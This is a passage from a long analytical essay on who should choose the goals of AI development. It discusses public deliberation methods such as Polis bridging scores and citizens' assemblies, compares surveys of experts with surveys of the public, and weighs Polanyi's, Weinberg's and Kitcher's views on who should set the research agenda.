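| Grid operators should publish their AI safety tests | 55 of 78 | 13 of 18 | 71% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |
| AI should advise parole boards | 7 of 78 | 17 of 18 | 25% | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 |

The statement about the grid is the most popular, but the one about safety tests wins because both groups like it. This rule protects group B from being outvoted on everything. It also lets 18 people block a goal that 71 others want, and it tends to favor safeguards that few people oppose over choices between goals. The groups depend on which statements people submitted.

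Bridging scores can inform a longer process of writing policy. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 turned points of consensus into policy clauses, which experts and the public revised before a final vote.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to draft a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. They gathered 1,000 people, according to Tech Policy Press. The participants, all American, cast more than 38,000 votes on rules for a chatbot and proposed rules of their own. The organisers built the constitution from statements with high bridging scores.

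About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on each version. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests and did about as well in language and maths. Anthropic didn't replace its own constitution, but it later added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this work.

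OpenAI tried a different method in 2025, which it called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from many countries ranked several possible answers to prompts on contested subjects, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what its Model Spec would recommend. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some of the Model Spec's wording and left other parts alone.

Both exercises were about how models behave. Neither company asked whether it should build models that prove theorems, run power grids or find software flaws. People who helped write a rule about objectivity for Anthropic had no say in which subjects or tasks its next model would be better at.

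### Who sets the question, and who turns up?

Organisers make many decisions before the discussion begins. Meta chose the four countries and the subject of its forum, so participants could say how humanlike a chatbot should be but had no vote on whether Meta should spend its money on chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll built around the proposals in a Colorado law on AI that makes decisions about people. Participants who thought the state should address a different issue would have had trouble getting that view into the results.

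The Swiss assembly avoided this problem by letting its members pick the issues, but its organiser could benefit from the result. EPFL's AI Center ran the assembly, and its own professor gave the opening lecture. In one proposal, the members asked for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have reached the same view on funding with a different lecturer. But people can only judge the bias they notice, and it is very hard to notice what a speaker has left out. Choosing an organiser with no stake in the outcome would be an easy improvement.

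People who accept an invitation also differ from those who decline. In Switzerland, 11% of questionnaire respondents placed themselves on the right of the political scale, but only 7% of those who volunteered did. University graduates made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers. The weighted draw brought the final shares to 8% on the right and 38% graduates, so it helped with politics but overcorrected for education. A draw can only balance traits that organisers measure, though, and about 90% of the people who got a letter never answered.

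Meta's forum had a similar problem. Its polling firm interviewed about 16,000 people from opt-in panels, and roughly one in ten of them took part. Only 39% of those invited turned up, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. In Germany, participants and the control group already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before the discussions began. For example, participants were a full point less willing to let people use chatbots for romance. In the United States, the groups differed on only one question. Comparing changes instead of levels reduces this problem, but the German results are still harder to apply to Germans in general, whatever weighting the organisers use.

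It is also unclear how long the changes last. Participants answered the second survey after the event, when the arguments were still fresh. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, most of AI's effect had faded within a year. The effects of deliberation might last longer, because people hear both sides and reason through the arguments themselves, or they might also fade once people return to their usual news and friends. Organisers could find out by surveying both groups again after a year. How long the changes last matters a lot if the results are to guide a fusion programme that runs for decades, but less if they inform a decision a company has to make next month.

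### Can AI stand in for the participants?

Recruiting people and paying them for a weekend is expensive, so researchers have tried using AI in their place. Some build an agent that interviews a real person and then argues on that person's behalf. Others ask a model to imagine a citizen of a given age, sex and region. The evidence is much better for agents that represent real people.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested agents of the first kind. The agents take turns discussing a policy while a separate AI writer redrafts it. In 1,000 trial runs with imaginary people, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget among four priorities instead, such as limits on government surveillance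 and consent for the use of personal data, so that more money for one meant less for the others.

The researchers scored each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched what that person had wanted. For example, if someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 each, a fifth of the money has moved, so the match is 80 out of 100. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude. These factors are unrelated to the quality of a person's views. In the human part of the study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system.

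In the human part of the study, 746 Americans each tried three methods. They rated speaking for themselves at 7.6 out of 10, having an agent speak for them at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues say the agents recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single AI and people speaking for themselves, but that figure fits only one of their three satisfaction measures. On the ratings above, the agents recovered a little over half.

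Participants "speaking for themselves" were in a discussion with four AI agents, so the study can't show how agents compare with a real citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one said the agent got "steamrolled". The researchers measured how people felt about the process, not whether the agents reached the decisions their owners would have reached together. An agent also can't learn on its owner's behalf. Participants changed their own budgets by 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them and by 15.4 points when they took part directly.

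AI models playing imaginary citizens do far worse at matching real opinion. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol play 640 Koreans with realistic life stories and answer eight policy questions from national surveys. Its answers were on average 31 percentage points away from those of real Koreans. Guessing 50% every time would have been only about nine points off, because the real answers were fairly evenly divided. On one question, about work and family, all 640 imaginary citizens chose the same side, while real people split 61% to 39%.

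The model was also bad at predicting how views would differ between groups, such as older and younger people. In 110 comparisons, it got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. Five other models were no more reliable. Richer life stories didn't improve the answers. Step-by-step reasoning might have, but the researchers had switched it off.

Much of the apparent persuasion in the simulated discussions had little to do with the other characters' arguments. The characters answered each other politely, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. But when Jang and colleagues had each character argue alone, unable to see what the others wrote, the groups in five of the six models ended up in nearly the same place on average. Characters based on real participants in a 2017 Korean poll about two nuclear reactors also failed to reproduce how those people's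 opinions had changed.

Jang and colleagues suggest using such simulations to collect arguments. An organiser could run one before an assembly on AI and the electricity grid to check whether the briefing materials had missed an objection that a farmer or a hospital manager might raise. Real farmers and hospital managers would still have to decide whether they found the objection convincing.

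## What do experts want, and where do they part from the public?

An engineer can probably judge better than a citizens' assembly whether AI could balance an electricity grid. But people also ask experts questions on which their training gives them much less of an advantage. "Will a fusion power station supply the grid by 2040?" calls for a forecast, which can be checked in 2040. "Could AI find a wall material that survives inside a reactor?" calls for a judgement of feasibility, which a laboratory can test. "Should AI developers put fusion before better government?" calls for a value judgement, which no test can settle.

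### Combining experts' forecasts

Experts often disagree, so researchers have developed ways to combine their answers. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s:

1. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and they answer separately.
2. The coordinator shows them the range of answers and the reasons behind them, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers, or explain why they won't.
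4. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much. The coordinator then reports the result, often as a median.

Anonymity stops a famous professor from swaying the group by reputation alone. But experts may still move toward the median to avoid being the odd one out, so agreement at the end doesn't prove that anyone learned anything.

Delphi studies usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to experts with better records. In his classical model, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser can check. For each quantity, they give a middle figure, a low figure that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert judges her own uncertainty well, about nine in ten true answers should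 fall inside her range, split evenly around the middle figure.

Each expert gets two scores. Calibration is the probability that someone who judged uncertainty perfectly would do at least this badly by luck. Information rises as the ranges get narrower, because an expert who says "between one and a thousand years" is nearly always right and no help. The weight is:

weight = calibration × information

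Suppose a physicist and an engineer each answer ten test questions, with these invented results:

| | Truth below range | In lower half | In upper half | Above range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 81% |
| Engineer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 19% |

The engineer gave narrower ranges, but four true answers fell outside them when only one should have. If the physicist puts the chance of fusion power by 2040 at 30% and the engineer puts it at 70%, the weighted forecast is 38%, while a simple average is 50%.

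A calibration score of 0.10 means that a perfectly calibrated person would do as badly as the engineer one time in ten, so she may just have been unlucky. The test questions also have to resemble the real one, because a good record of forecasting steel prices doesn't show that someone can forecast fusion.

Nobody can have a record of accuracy on value judgements, because there are no correct answers to compare them with. Even if a fusion station opened in 2039, a critic could still argue that the money should have gone to the courts. An organiser could test experts on related facts, such as what the station would cost or what voters would say about it. But using those scores to weight the experts' value judgements would give the best forecasters' values extra influence for no good reason.

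Delphi can be used for value questions because it doesn't require correct answers, but agreement on values is even harder to interpret than agreement on a forecast. In 1970 Murray Turoff, an American information scientist, proposed the policy Delphi, a version designed to bring out the strongest opposing positions. It seems better suited to choosing goals because it shows decision-makers what the experts disagree about.

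### What AI researchers say should be built

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed 475 people about both feasibility and values. The survey accompanied AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research that covers 17 topics, including scientific discovery, sustainability and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Decoder reports that 67% of respondents were academics and 53% came from North America. According to a forum post by van der Weij, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the survey, 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly.

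The second result doesn't clearly show that experts reject the plan to build general intelligence first. Few people would vote against an "acceptable" balance, and a company could pursue AGI while insisting on one. Some respondents may also have rejected the pursuit of AGI only because they thought current methods wouldn't get there. If so, the rapid progress since the survey could have changed their priorities as well as their forecasts.

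O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked about public money in a much larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the survey, but the replies they analysed came from only 4.3% of those invited.

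The researchers clearly favoured government funding for AI in healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. The Genesis Mission has different priorities, since much of its money may come from the military. However, the survey asked how funding should change in each area, so respondents could ask for more in one without accepting less in another. A majority of the researchers also thought the technology industry had too much influence over priorities for AI research.

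O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. The researchers treat this as a corrective to the attention that such risks receive. The result is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because even the top worry drew less than 11% and another 4% named alignment and control. The question also asked for only one worry, and someone who worries most about misinformation may still want developers to work hard on preventing a catastrophe.

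About half of the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and they were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This belief may make people want faster development, or people who want AGI may be more inclined to think it is inevitable.

### Should anyone build AI that can feel?

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same question about what to build (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). In the survey, subjective experience meant having a first-person view of the world, with perceptions such as sights and sounds, and feelings such as pleasure or pain. The researchers had published in leading machine-learning conferences or journals, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation didn't reveal the topic, so it shouldn't have attracted mainly people with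 strong views on machine consciousness.

Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreed. Only 17% of the researchers agreed, and 59% disagreed.

The public and researchers were 24 points apart on "never build". Different timelines don't explain the gap, since both groups' median estimate of when AI with subjective experience would be as likely as not to exist was 2050. Different views of the danger could explain part of it, since 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. But that difference is only 13 points, so the groups may also differ in values.

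The two groups were closer on precautions. Most of the public (85%) and most researchers (68%) wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now. The question didn't specify whether the safeguards should protect people or the AI systems, so some of this agreement may come from respondents reading it differently.

### What the paired surveys found

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts. Both surveys took place between August and October 2024:

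| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Worried more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
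| Want more control over AI in my own life | 57% | 55% |

Experts and the public differ widely in the first three rows, which are mainly forecasts, but nearly agree in the last two, which are closer to measures of what people want. An expert who expects a good future with AI could therefore support the same AI law as a member of the public who expects a bad one.

O'Donovan and colleagues found something similar when they compared their survey of researchers with an official 2023 survey of the British public. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Experts' optimism doesn't mean they have overlooked the dangers. In an earlier survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both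 high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

A more recent comparison found much less optimism among experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) analysed answers that 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public gave in 2025. Among practitioners, 46% thought AI was bad for society now and 51% thought it would be bad in the long term, compared with 83% and 77% of the public. In addition, 56% of the public and 21% of practitioners said AI had no overall benefit in any of the listed areas, which included research and healthcare.

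These figures may not be typical of either group. Loakman and Lin recruited their mostly European sample through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The Pew Research Center, which ran the two American surveys, recruited its public panel at random. The gap between practitioners and the public is more believable than the exact percentages, because it appears in both studies.

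### Why do experts and the public disagree?

Experts may be more optimistic about AI because they know more about it. In the Pew surveys, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. But if technical knowledge made people optimistic, technology workers outside AI should also be more positive than other people. In Loakman and Lin's public sample, their views didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. These workers made up 30% of the sample, only about 60 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

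Meta's forum is a more direct test of how learning about AI changes people's views, although its participants learned about chatbots rather than AI as a whole. The Americans who took part became only slightly more positive about AI's impact. Knowledge may explain some of the gap between experts and the public, but a short course is unlikely to close it.

**Self-interest.** Experts have good reason to expect AI to benefit them, since many of them earn their living from it. Where they work also seems to affect their views. In the Pew surveys, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may be protecting their employers, or they may have seen safety work that outsiders haven't. People who trust AI companies are also more likely to take jobs at them.

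Copyright is harder to explain this way. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners would let companies train models on public data without consent, compared with 4% of the public. They suggest that easier access to data could benefit practitioners' pay and careers. But in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 43% of researchers in industry and 47% in universities wanted companies to get creators' explicit permission. If financial interest explained the answers, industry researchers should have been much more opposed to this requirement than university researchers.

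Men are more positive about AI than women are, and most AI experts are men. Among the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39.

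Gender therefore explains about a sixth of that gap. Even female experts (36%) were more positive than men in the general public (22%). Education, income and age may explain more, but the published comparisons don't separate their effects.

Experts and the public may not mean the same thing by "AI" when they answer survey questions. In the Pew surveys, 79% of experts thought that Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they did so themselves. An expert might count spam filters, route planners and fraud checks, while someone else might count only chatbots. If so, their answers about AI's effect on society are partly about different technologies.

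Dreksler and colleagues defined the technology for both experts and the public, and the two groups' forecasts were very similar. This fits the explanation that the groups disagree elsewhere because they have different systems in mind, although the forecasts may also be similar because neither group has much evidence about machine consciousness. A pollster could test the explanation by describing a particular system, such as one that plans an electricity grid, to half of each group and asking the other half about "AI" in general.

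### Who counts as an expert?

The surveys define experts differently, so someone who sells AI to banks could count as an expert in one and a member of the public in another. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning venues, while O'Donovan and colleagues also included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Pew drew its experts from 21 conferences, whose topics included business, ethics and government as well as technical research. Loakman and Lin let people identify themselves as practitioners, then removed those who rated their own knowledge of AI below a cutoff.

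Low response rates make it hard to know whether the experts who answered are typical. Pew got replies from 12% of the experts it contacted, after a poor first attempt led it to offer a $25 gift card. Its public survey had a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. But Pew can weight the public's answers to match the population on traits such as age and education. It can't do this for AI experts, because nobody has reliable figures on who they are.

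The expert surveys barely represent many countries. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in 92 countries, but a quarter were in the United States and only 8% in China. Of the 714 researchers in low- and middle-income countries, 60% were in China or India, and fewer than 300 were in the other 45 countries combined. The survey was only in English. Pew's experts all lived in the United States, and too few were Black, Hispanic or employed in government for Pew to report their views separately.

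These samples also include few of the people who build the most advanced systems. More than three-quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and Dreksler and colleagues recommend a separate study of researchers who develop frontier AI.

The missing disciplines may matter even more for choosing goals. AI researchers know how to train a model, but they usually don't know why a benefits office makes mistakes or what would make a fusion plant affordable. They seem to accept that they need help with other questions. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, about three-quarters of AI researchers rated the expertise of neuroscientists and psychologists as very or extremely important for determining whether an AI system has subjective experience, and about as many said the same of technical AI experts. A panel on better government would similarly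 need people who run benefits offices and people who study courts, few of whom publish at machine-learning conferences.

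## Should public preferences set the agenda?

If experts have no special authority on values, the choice of goals seems to belong to the public, even though most people know little about the options. Scientists and philosophers have long debated a similar question about who should decide what science works on. The chemist Michael Polanyi wanted scientists to decide for themselves, while the physicist Alvin Weinberg wanted people outside each field to have a say in judging that field. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science should follow the agenda a well-informed public would choose.

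### Polanyi: let scientists choose

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that several helpers have to finish quickly. If the helpers split the pieces equally and work alone, hardly any pieces will fit together. They do better working in sight of each other, because each can look for the piece that someone else's last move has made possible. A boss who directed every move would slow the team to the speed of one person. Scientists coordinate by reading each other's results, just as the helpers do by watching each other, and Polanyi thinks buyers and sellers do something similar by watching prices.

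Polanyi also thought that nobody could steer science toward public benefits, because nobody can predict them. In his words, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what practical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

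The story shows that Einstein couldn't have planned for nuclear energy. But the bomb came from the Manhattan Project, which had a single goal, so steering research worked once the basic physics was in place. Polanyi accepts that scientists may turn to public tasks in an emergency, and his account leaves out industrial and government laboratories, which build most advanced AI. His argument is therefore a good reason to let mathematicians choose which theorems to work on with AI, but it offers little guidance on what OpenAI or the Department of Energy should build. The helpers in his puzzle analogy also need to see each other's pieces, and AI companies keep much of their best work secret.

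### Weinberg: ask the neighbours

Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which depended on government money. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (Weinberg, 1963), he complained that panels of specialists always want more money for their own field. They can judge whether a field is ready for progress and whether its researchers are any good, which he called internal criteria. They are much worse at judging why society should pay for it. For that he proposed three external criteria: whether the work helps neighbouring sciences, whether it serves a worthwhile technology, and whether it serves human welfare and values. He then tried them out on five fields:

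| Field | Readiness and people | Help to other sciences | Technological and social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Excellent | Excellent | Very high |
| High-energy physics | Excellent | Poor | Almost none directly |
| Nuclear energy | Good | Wide | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Able people, unclear methods | Mostly to each other | Relevant to all of life |
| Human spaceflight | Able people, unknown dangers | Poor | Remote |

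The method makes people give reasons, but they can still be wrong. Weinberg admitted that he was biased toward nuclear energy. He thought that ten or fifteen years of work could produce reactors able to run on the earth's uranium and thorium for millions of years. Such reactors still supply very little electricity, while CERN, a high-energy physics laboratory, produced the web. Weinberg knew that such surprises happened but thought them too rare to plan around.

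Weinberg's criteria are still useful for AI. Darío Gil's test for the Genesis Mission, that a problem should have "good data scaling laws", measures only whether the problem is ready for progress, not how much it matters. As a goal for AI, better government would look much like the behavioural sciences in Weinberg's table, since it matters to nearly everyone but nobody is sure how to make progress on it.

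Weinberg recognised that someone has to define a society's values before anyone can judge social merit. In a 1964 sequel, he left the choice between science and other public spending mainly to politicians. He thought that hard choices arise only when research gets expensive, and he was happy for society to fund small projects that fail every external test. A data centre that uses gigawatts of power is easily expensive enough to force a hard choice.

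### Kitcher: what would an informed public choose?

Kitcher, in *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Science can't simply aim at truth. An ordinary room contains endless truths in a single hour, and hardly any are worth knowing.
2. Which truths are worth knowing depends on what people need and what they are curious about.
3. Needs and curiosity compete for the same resources, people's needs differ, and no common scale measures them all.
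4. Everyone sees only part of the picture. Scientists know their own fields, and other people know their own urgent needs but not what research could do about them.
5. When friends plan something together, they don't just vote on their first preferences. They learn what the options are and why others rank them differently, then look for a plan that everyone can live with.
6. So the right agenda is the one that representatives of every point of view would choose in an ideal version of that discussion.

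Kitcher calls research that follows this agenda well-ordered science. In the ideal discussion, scientists first teach the representatives what research has found and what it might find next. Each representative then learns what the others want and why. Kitcher repeats a story from Gordon Conway, an agricultural ecologist, whose field workers were surprised that African herders wanted vaccines for their livestock more than for their children. The workers understood why when they learned that everyone would starve if the goats died.

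The representatives next agree on moral limits to research. Finally, they compare bundles of projects at different budgets and look for one they all support. If they can't agree, they choose by majority vote among the bundles that everyone considers acceptable. The worst outcome, in Kitcher's view, is a majority vote when no bundle is acceptable to everyone.

Current practice is far from this. According to American Scientist, Kitcher uses the term "external elitism" for the present system, in which scientists and their funders decide. The Genesis Mission would fit this description, since officials and national laboratories chose its challenges.

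### Is the ideal any use?

Nobody could actually hold the discussion Kitcher describes, and he doesn't want anyone to try. He replies to critics that he is describing a destination, and that social scientists can look for institutions that get close to it. Larroulet Philippi (2019) objects in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that nobody knows where that destination is.

Kitcher gives one example of what the representatives would choose. He thinks they would fund research on each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy the disease is to study. Suppose one disease causes 80% of the suffering and another causes 20%, but people with the second are much worse off. Under Kitcher's rule, the first disease would get 80% of the money and the second 20%. Larroulet Philippi points out that the representatives might instead give priority to the worst-off patients,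 or spend equally on both diseases. Even if they accepted Kitcher's rule, they couldn't use it to choose between medicine, education and cosmology.

This objection seems right about the details. Nobody could use Kitcher's ideal to work out whether fusion should get 12% or 15% of a budget. But the ideal can still reveal large mistakes. Kitcher cites an estimate that the diseases and disabilities of more than 90% of humanity get less than 10% of biomedical investment, and it is hard to imagine representatives of all humanity agreeing to that. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, suggests this more modest use. If participants in the ideal discussion would probably reject an agenda, that is a reason to reconsider it, though it doesn't settle what the agenda should be.

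Polanyi's supporters would say that nobody can plan discoveries through discussion. Kitcher replies that their evidence is anecdotal. A patient who hears that a few people recovered without treatment would still want to know how often that happens before refusing it. Funders likewise need to know how often undirected research produces something valuable and how often directed research fails. If undirected research does well, informed citizens could reserve part of the budget for gifted scientists to follow their hunches. The reply is fair, but the question remains open until somebody collects the figures.

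Majorities could also neglect minorities. Suppose 2% of people have a disability that an AI system could help with, and everyone else would prefer cheaper electricity. In Kitcher's discussion, the 2% have a representative, the others are committed to taking her needs seriously, and the group votes only after it has looked for a plan she can accept. Real voters may be less considerate, and even in Kitcher's version the majority wins if no plan is acceptable to everyone. A real institution would need a voting rule that protects minorities without relying on goodwill.

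Private money is a bigger problem when applying the ideal to AI. Kitcher expects markets to produce "a travesty of well-ordered science", because companies serve the uninformed wishes of people who can pay. But *Commercialization and the Limits of Well Ordered Science* argues that he takes too little account of how commerce has changed research. Even a perfect public agenda wouldn't affect a company that pays for its own computers unless governments used laws, taxes or contracts to influence the company.

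### Can citizens choose the ends and experts the means?

A common compromise is to let citizens choose the goals and experts decide how to reach them. This works when the methods differ only in cost and effectiveness. If citizens want cheaper electricity, for example, engineers can decide which model forecasts demand best. But the compromise doesn't work when people care about the method itself. Kitcher gives the example of the Tuskegee experiment, where no goal could justify American researchers leaving Black men's syphilis untreated to study the disease.

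It also fails when a faster method is more dangerous. Suppose experts have two plans for developing fusion power with AI. In the fast plan, AI agents run the laboratories with little supervision. It would take eight years and has a 2% chance of a serious accident. In the slow plan, people approve each experiment. It would take 12 years and has a 0.5% chance of one. Both plans have the same goal, so citizens who have chosen fusion still haven't chosen between them.

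If fusion power were worth $50 billion a year, the fast plan would gain $200 billion by delivering it four years sooner. It would also add 1.5 percentage points to the risk of an accident. On these figures, the fast plan is better only if an accident would cost less than about $13.3 trillion. If the added risk were really three points, the limit would be $6.7 trillion.

Experts should estimate the risk, but they have no special authority on how many deaths would outweigh four years of cheap power, or on whether the laboratory's neighbours should bear the danger while the whole country gets the electricity. Johnston (2018) recounts that Weinberg later used the word "trans-science" for problems that need social as well as scientific methods. *Science and Trans-Science*, a letter in response to Weinberg, separates questions that science can't answer yet from those it can never answer. The exact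 chance of an accident with a new technology may be in the first group, but how much danger is worth accepting is in the second.

Citizens can't settle that question in advance either, because they may not know the slow plan exists until an engineer describes it, and learning the risks may change their minds about fusion. It would be better for experts and citizens to take turns. Experts could describe several plans, citizens could set a limit on the risk, and experts could then look for the fastest plan within that limit and report back if their estimates changed. Experts would still have some influence over values, because they would choose which plans to describe.

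### Why should preferences count at all?

People usually know a lot about what would improve their own lives, as the herders did, so their preferences are evidence about welfare. But other evidence can outweigh them. Suppose 60% of a town's residents want an AI tutor in the schools, but a good trial finds that pupils learn less with it. A funder who cared only about welfare would drop the tutor.

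Another reason is self-government, the idea that people have a claim to help decide what shapes their lives even if somebody else would decide better. On this view, the town may keep its tutor. But self-government requires people to take part. Keren points out that following an imaginary vote doesn't let anyone govern themselves, and it doesn't make people better citizens, as real participation might. Self-government therefore supports holding real votes and assemblies, but not Kitcher's ideal or polls of simulated citizens.

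Keren also argues that treating people as equals doesn't mean giving everyone an equal say on every question. If two projects differ only in which curiosity they satisfy, the choice matters more to the scientists who will spend their lives on the work. People have a right to spend their own money on research, within limits. This is a good defence for a company that wants to build a better protein model, but a much weaker one for a company whose model could help strangers attack a hospital, because the patients never agreed to the risk.

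Public preferences may also matter for legitimacy, which requires decision-makers to be accountable, as with the closed shopping street. An accountable government doesn't have to follow every poll. Elected politicians can legitimately fund fusion even when most people would rather prioritize improving government, as long as voters can remove them. The demand for accountability is strongest when public money is involved or when nobody can opt out, as with a decision to build superintelligence.

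An ordinary poll is mainly useful as evidence about welfare, and it is more useful when respondents understand the options well. It does little for self-government or legitimacy, since answering a pollster gives respondents no power.

### What if people would want something else?

Teaching people about the options can correct their mistakes, but it may not change preferences they have adapted to a bad situation. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, after a famine, in which nearly half the widowers but only about one in forty widows said their health was less than good. The widows were probably no healthier, but they may have learned to expect less. Similarly, someone who has always waited months for a benefits decision may not think to ask for AI that would speed it up.

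Letting officials correct such preferences is dangerous, because they could dismiss any answer they disliked as adaptive. A safer test is to give people the better option and ask them again. For example, a city could speed up one benefits office for a year and see whether its users then ranked better government higher than before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, took the idea of correcting preferences much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent system should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up closer together. The system would act where those wishes agreed. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful person would give him box B.

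Fred is an easy case, because he wants the diamond all along and would be grateful for it. It is much harder to predict what he would want after decades of learning, and the present Fred might reject the answer. His eventual wishes could also depend on what he learned first. Larroulet Philippi's objection to Kitcher applies even more strongly here, since people would have to trust the system's account of wishes that nobody has yet. Even if the system were right, its predictions would replace people's own choices.

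*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI alignment shouldn't start from preferences. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and a ranking of preferences leaves those out. Some values may also be impossible to place on a single scale. The paper proposes that the people affected agree on standards that suit an AI system's role, such as those for a good assistant, and that the system follow them.

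Their proposal concerns how AI systems behave, but the criticism also applies to choosing goals. Suppose two people rank fusion first, one to cut her bills and the other to protect the climate. If natural gas became very cheap, she might put something else first while he wouldn't. A poll that recorded only their rankings would miss this difference, so pollsters should also ask for reasons. Kitcher would probably agree, since a review of his book *Science in a Democratic Society* reports that he rejects the idea that value judgements merely express preferences. But people also disagree about values and standards, so somebody would still have to find out which ones they could accept.

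### Those who can't answer a poll

Future people will live with today's choices but can't comment on them. Many of the taxpayers who will pay for the nuclear clean-up on the Genesis list weren't alive when the government made the waste. Kitcher would have the representatives consider the needs of future generations much as they would the needs of people in other countries, though he isn't sure this is enough.

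It is hard to know whether people in 2150 will care more about fusion or mathematics, partly because their preferences will depend on what people build now. But they will almost certainly want clean water and the ability to undo their ancestors' mistakes. Concern for them is therefore a better argument for avoiding permanent harm than for pursuing any particular goal.

Pollsters rarely ask children what they want, though children can tell them. Even Anthropic's large American survey excluded children under 16. Researchers could interview older children, and parents could speak for younger ones, but parents' and children's interests sometimes differ. For example, a parent might welcome an AI tutor that frees up the evening, while the child would rather do homework with the parent.

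Animals have no opinions about AI policy, but researchers can learn something about what animals want, for example by measuring how hard a hen will push a weighted door to reach a nest. In Kitcher's discussion, animals come up when the representatives decide who has rights that research must respect. Such rights could rule out cruel experiments, but they give a project no credit for helping animals. An AI model that predicts which chemicals are poisonous could spare many laboratory rats, but a ranking based on human preferences would reflect that only as far as people cared about rats. Someone could speak for the rats in the discussion, but the rats couldn't replace that person for doing it badly.

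## How can conflicting preferences be combined into one agenda?

After a funder decides whose preferences count, it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose 100 people rank three goals for AI: fusion power, coordination tools that help people trade and bargain, and better public services.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Fusion | Coordination | Services |
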